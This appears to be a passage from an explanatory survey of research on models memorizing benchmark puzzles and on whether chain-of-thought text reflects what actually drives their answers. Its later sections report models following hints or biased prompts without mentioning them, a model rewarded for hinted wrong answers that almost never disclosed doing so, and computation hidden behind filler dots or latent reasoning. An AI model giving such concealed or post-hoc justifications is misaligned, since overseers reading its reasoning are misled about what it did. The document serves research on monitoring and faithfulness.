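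Telling the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording narrowed the gap only to 47 points. It helped o1 more, raising its score on the changed problems to 41.0%. The models' tendency to correct supposed mistakes therefore explains part of the failure, but probably not most of it. The instruction also made some models too literal, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%.

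Demonstrations also helped a little. Yan and colleagues showed nine models other changed problems with their solutions, which raised accuracy by about 4 points with one demonstration and 10 with five. The models did especially badly on changed problems that had no solution, and none scored above 15% on these without help. One demonstration of an unsolvable problem, together with the instruction about literal wording, raised the average by 27 points, but DeepSeek R1 improved only from 3% to 11%.

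A model can reach the new answer and then discard it. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes math problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. In one, the answer changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then stated that a length can't be negative and wrote "100-|-1|=20". That expression equals 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. An inability to do the new calculation can't explain this failure. Models repeated original answers less often on newer problem sets, as expected if contamination was part of the cause.

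Recall is sometimes hard to distinguish from a guess based on general knowledge. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), researchers removed or altered some of the example translations in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Models gave some answers they couldn't have derived from the remaining text. They might have memorized the published solutions or relied on what they knew of better-documented languages.

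### Memorization and skill can grow together

Knights-and-knaves puzzles let researchers control what a model has memorized. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ana were lying, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would make Ana a knight too, which is a contradiction. So Ana is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben says instead that exactly one of them is a knight, then Ana is the knave and Ben is the knight.

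Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini on such puzzles, with up to 1,000 for each number of people. They then changed a statement or part of one and checked whether the model could still solve the puzzle. Their memorization score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of them after the change, scores 0.5. On the eight-person puzzles used in training, scores reached about that level.

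An unreliable model can also get a high score without memorizing anything. If it has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, familiar or new, it will fail the changed version of 30% of the puzzles it solves, and its score will be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is stronger evidence of memorization.

Changing names or the order of statements reduced accuracy less than changing the logic did. The exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, where accuracy was close to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models failed to apply the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. That error is closer to misreading the puzzle than to recalling the answer to a particular one.

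Memorization didn't prevent the models from learning. As training continued, Llama3-8B's memorization score rose, but of the puzzles it had solved, it failed a smaller share once they were changed. Both can happen because the model solves more training puzzles overall. For example, a model might first solve 20 of 100 puzzles and fail 16 of those after they are changed, then later solve 90 and fail 45 of those. Its score, which is measured against all 100 puzzles, rises from 0.16 to 0.45, while the share of solved puzzles it fails after the change falls from 80% to 50%.

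Training on puzzles with a given number of people also generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. A model that has seen a test's questions may therefore have both memorized answers and learned a skill, and we can't tell from its score on those questions how much is due to each.

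*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applies a similar test to the GSM8K math problems. According to Malek and colleagues, changing the numbers or adding irrelevant information lowered the scores of common models. A small drop is weak evidence of memorization, because a model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 questions by chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and irrelevant information tests a different skill, picking out the facts needed to solve the problem.

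### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

Outsiders rarely know what was in a commercial model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch. The puzzles used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying them in that order to APPL gives NCCY and then CCYN. The model writes the intermediate string as its chain of thought.

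The models solved all the puzzles like those in training and almost none of the others. In the table, R stands for replacing the letters and M for moving the first letter.

| Training | Test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R then R, R then M, M then R | M then M | 100% | 0.01% |
| R then M | M then R | 0% | 100% |
| 4 letters | 3 or 5 letters | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the model made the first move correctly but got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues think it copied the most similar pattern from its training. In the second row, the model wrote the steps in the order it had learned. The answer was still right because these two operations give the same result in either order.

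They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes unreliable as puzzles move away from it. They support this with a bound on the average error, or loss, on test puzzles:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R̂*<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on *n* training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the training and test puzzles differ, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that errors must increase when the puzzles change. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is uninformative because the loss can never exceed *B*.

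Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on two operations, may reveal little about models trained on a large part of the web. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, transformers solved new problems only after sufficiently varied training. Zhao and colleagues' training data had very little variety, so it did little to make their models learn anything general.

They defend using small models by arguing that researchers can tell whether a puzzle is really new only if they fully control the training data. They also trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter puzzles. On new combinations of operations, LLaMA got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step puzzles, both models scored 100% on two-step puzzles, 0% on one-step puzzles and at most 0.3% on three-step puzzles. Randomly changing 5% of the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 32% for LLaMA and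 10% for Qwen.

These results answer the objection about size but not the one about variety, since the added training was just as narrow. The models failed on one-step puzzles even though they could do the first step of every two-step puzzle, probably because they had learned to always write two steps. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model could learn a new task quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data. They acknowledge that their letter puzzles may not capture the richness of ordinary language.

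### Changed puzzles in 2026

More recent tests suggest that the gap has narrowed a lot for some models but not for others. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, the puzzle is how three girls can share an umbrella without getting wet, and the answer is that it isn't raining. In the changed version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. The researchers gave the original and changed riddles to nine models and 100 adults.

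| Solver | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the changed riddles, models gave a trick answer where the plain one was correct. People more often made the opposite mistake and took genuine riddles literally. They mostly gave the plain answer to the changed riddles, even when the question ended with "How is this possible?", which could reasonably suggest a trick.

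To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. But memorizing a riddle evidently does not always prevent a model from solving the changed version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the changed riddles differed by 61 points.

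Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without extended reasoning. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on well-known probability paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the same problems were disguised. The models without a chain of thought did worst.

One disguised problem reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the player wants the valuable one. After the player picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one. If the player first picked the valuable sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If the player picked the car, the host would show the ordinary sheep only half the time. The first case is therefore twice as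 likely, so the player should stay, which wins with probability 2/3. Several models recommended switching, the right answer to the famous version.

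## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that gives the original answer to a changed puzzle can still write plausible steps leading to it, and someone who reads only those steps may not notice that the answer came from the familiar version. Researchers test for such omissions by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether it appears in the chain of thought.

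### Demonstrations in which the answer is always (A)

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the right answer was always (A). Each demonstration was still correct, but a model could follow the pattern and answer (A) without solving the problem.

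Suppose the next question is the earlier puzzle about three people swapping balls, and asks which ball Bob has at the end. The options are (A) red, (B) green and (C) blue, and the right answer is green. A chain of thought that leaves out the swap between Bob and Claire ends with Bob holding the red ball, option (A). A reader might take this for an ordinary mistake.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the answer options in a prompt were ordered to favor one option, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose it. The models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

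Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested nine biases on a later version of GPT-3.5. In one test, a black square marked the right option in every demonstration and a wrong option in the new question. The model chose the marked option 52 percentage points more often than without the squares. In another, the prompt showed a question with a wrong answer and then asked it again, which made the model 36 points more likely to choose that answer. The researchers read 1,040 biased answers and found no mention of either influence.

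Despite these results, the steps may still have affected the answer. In the example about Bob, the pattern could have caused the model to leave out a swap, and the missing swap could have led to "red". To test whether an answer depends on the steps, an experimenter has to change the steps themselves.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four tests:

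- They cut the chain short and asked for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably settled on it before writing the remaining steps.
- They inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring what it wrote.
- They had a model reword the steps without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.
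- They replaced the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy is higher than with no chain at all, the model can benefit from extra computation that the text doesn't show.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written steps. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer depended on the altered step.

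The next table shows, for six of the eight sets, how much the answers depended on the steps. The two middle columns give the approximate share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake, averaged over the places where they did so.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
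| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on steps that don't help. Rewording the steps made little difference, which is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information. The dots didn't raise accuracy.

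Larger models often depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues found the same trend on addition problems, where dependence also fell as the problems got easier. Larger models probably depend less on steps because they can answer more questions without them. The trend doesn't extend to the smallest models, which gained little from writing steps.

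An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the mistake. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT stands for chain of thought) gives the hypothetical example of someone who is forced to say that everyone in France speaks Italian and is then asked to name the main language of Paris. Answering "French" would count as unfaithful in this kind of test, although it is correct and the speaker never believed the inserted sentence. A changed answer is therefore better evidence that the model relied on the written steps than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

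### Computation behind a row of dots

Dots hadn't helped LaMDA in 2022 either, but neither experiment trained a model to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to do this. Its task was to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

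On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a model that answered directly scored 66%, which is close to guessing, while a model that had dots before its answer scored 100%. The model without dots had gone through its training data 25 times, and the one with dots had gone through it five times.

The dots probably help because the model can use each one to add a different pair of strings. The next layer can then look for a third string that completes any of those sums. To check that the model was using the dots to compute the answer, the researchers retrained only the last attention layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the model had 60% of them.

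For the model to learn to use the dots, half the training examples had to show the sums of all the pairs, which it can calculate independently of one another. Training only on dots left accuracy at about 71% on slightly longer lists, roughly the same as answering directly. Training on a mixture of dots and ordinary chains, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, usually failed too.

Dots can't replace every chain of thought, because a dot adds room for parallel work but, unlike a written line, doesn't pass a result to the next step. If the number of dots grows at most polynomially with the input's length, a transformer can still solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. These probably don't include tracking five objects through a list of shuffles of any length.

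By 2026, some large models benefited from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with five demonstrations that contained filler. On an addition task that combines two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had not yet processed the question.

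Models will probably get better at reasoning without written steps as developers improve pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Some researchers also deliberately build models that reason this way. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are internal states that the model never turns into words. People therefore can't check the reasoning by reading it.

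### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Reasoning models write much longer chains, which leaves more room to mention what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

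They then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its steps and therefore mention hints more often. The rate of mentioning hints rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

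Reasoning models still do better than ordinary ones at acknowledging what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3. With black squares in the demonstrations, R1's rate was 25%, and the best ordinary model's was 3%. But when a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model mentioned that the question had changed its answer.

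A single percentage is a poor summary of how faithful reasoning models are, because the rate also depends on the model and on the method used to classify its chains. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues, and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same chains gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

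Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a coherent argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a preference for "yes" would explain both answers better than the arguments do.

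### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain can leave out a hint and still describe part of what determined the answer. In their experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. But replacing these chains with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through steps that never mentioned it, as in the example about Bob.

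When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 chains, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase as a sign that single chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This standard is generous because even if only 10% of chains mention the hint, 16 independent chains will include at least one mention about 81% of the time, yet a person reading one chain will usually miss it. Extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares.

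A stronger reply is that models can easily use these hints without writing anything down. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues distinguish between steps that justify an answer the model could have given anyway and steps that carry out a necessary computation. If a hint names option C, the model only has to copy it. If the hint instead gives the option's number as the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4, the answer is still C, but the model may have to write out the calculation to use it.

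Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated an earlier test on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when a hint required computation, they did so only at about the baseline rate. This supports the view that models do difficult work in the chain of thought. Similarly, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad rather than a full account of the reasoning.

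A model might need every line of a long solution to reach the answer and still leave out something that influenced the solution, such as a hint that affected which of several reasonable approaches it took. Which problems need written steps also depends on the model, and fewer will probably need them as models get better at reasoning without them.

### Giving one model's steps to another

If the steps contain useful work, another model should be able to use them. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models chains of thought written by three stronger ones, either in full or cut off at ten successive points. The weaker models either had to answer at once or could continue the reasoning first.

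On ZebraLogic's logic grid puzzles, the stronger models solved 80% to 96% by themselves and the weaker ones 8% to 62%. With complete chains, the weaker models came within an average of 3.6 points of the stronger ones. Much of this improvement could be copying, since a finished chain usually contains the answer. On AIME mathematics problems, weaker models that had to answer immediately were rarely correct until the answer appeared in the chain.

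The partial chains are better evidence. When a weaker model had to answer a logic puzzle at once, it typically first succeeded when the chain contained about 83% of the correct entries. When it could continue reasoning, it typically first succeeded with only about 38%. In the puzzle with three houses, this would be like learning that Ana lives in house 2 and working out the rest. The weaker model could have solved some of these puzzles alone, as must be expected, but its improvement with longer partial chains suggests that the steps also helped.

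This shows that the text contains useful information, but not that the model that wrote it relied on that information. Similarly, a written proof can help a student even if the teacher who wrote it already knew the result without it.

### Looking inside the model

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared written steps with a model's internal activity. They had GPT-5 label passages in mathematical reasoning as one of eight operations, such as deduction, arithmetic or recalling a formula. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the operation from the model's activations as it processed the passage.

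A classifier reading Qwen3-8B's internal activity ranked a passage with a given operation above one without it about 94% of the time. The figure was 85% for a classifier that saw only the words and 72% for one that saw only the passage's position in the chain. The internal activity therefore reflects the kind of step the model is writing, beyond the choice of words. Blocking the model's access to earlier reasoning also changed this activity at the start of a new step. However, GPT-5's labels for the operations matched the majority of human judges on only 76% of a sample. More importantly, a model could internally represent a step as a deduction even if it had already chosen its answer.

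Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence between steps more directly. They draw a graph of which earlier steps logically support each later one, then estimate how much the model's probabilities for that step depend on the supporting steps and on the others. The unfaithful share of a chain is

$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

where *D*<sub>1</sub> is the information that steps and the answer take from earlier steps outside their logical support, and *D*<sub>2</sub> is the information they take from the supporting steps. If "Cleo lives in house 3" follows from where Ana and Ben live, but the model's confidence in it also depends on an unrelated remark about tea, that dependence counts toward *D*<sub>1</sub>.

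Unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right. The measure can't replace tests with hints because it takes the question as given and covers only dependence among the steps. An influence that comes straight from the prompt wouldn't count as unfaithful.

### Helpful, valid and explanatory steps

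The claims that steps help a model, that they are valid, and that they explain its answer are separate. For example, the dots in Pfau and colleagues' study help a model, although they contain no reasoning to check.

A model can write invalid steps and still reach the right answer, just as demonstrations with invalid steps can still raise accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without comment. The model must have got the 13 from somewhere other than the written calculation.

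Showing that the written steps produced an answer requires evidence about what would have changed that answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues found biased but logically coherent reasoning in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions. In an example about oil spills, the model first wrote that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favored the opposite answer, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Checking the logic of the second argument wouldn't reveal the bias, but asking the question again without the biased prompt would.
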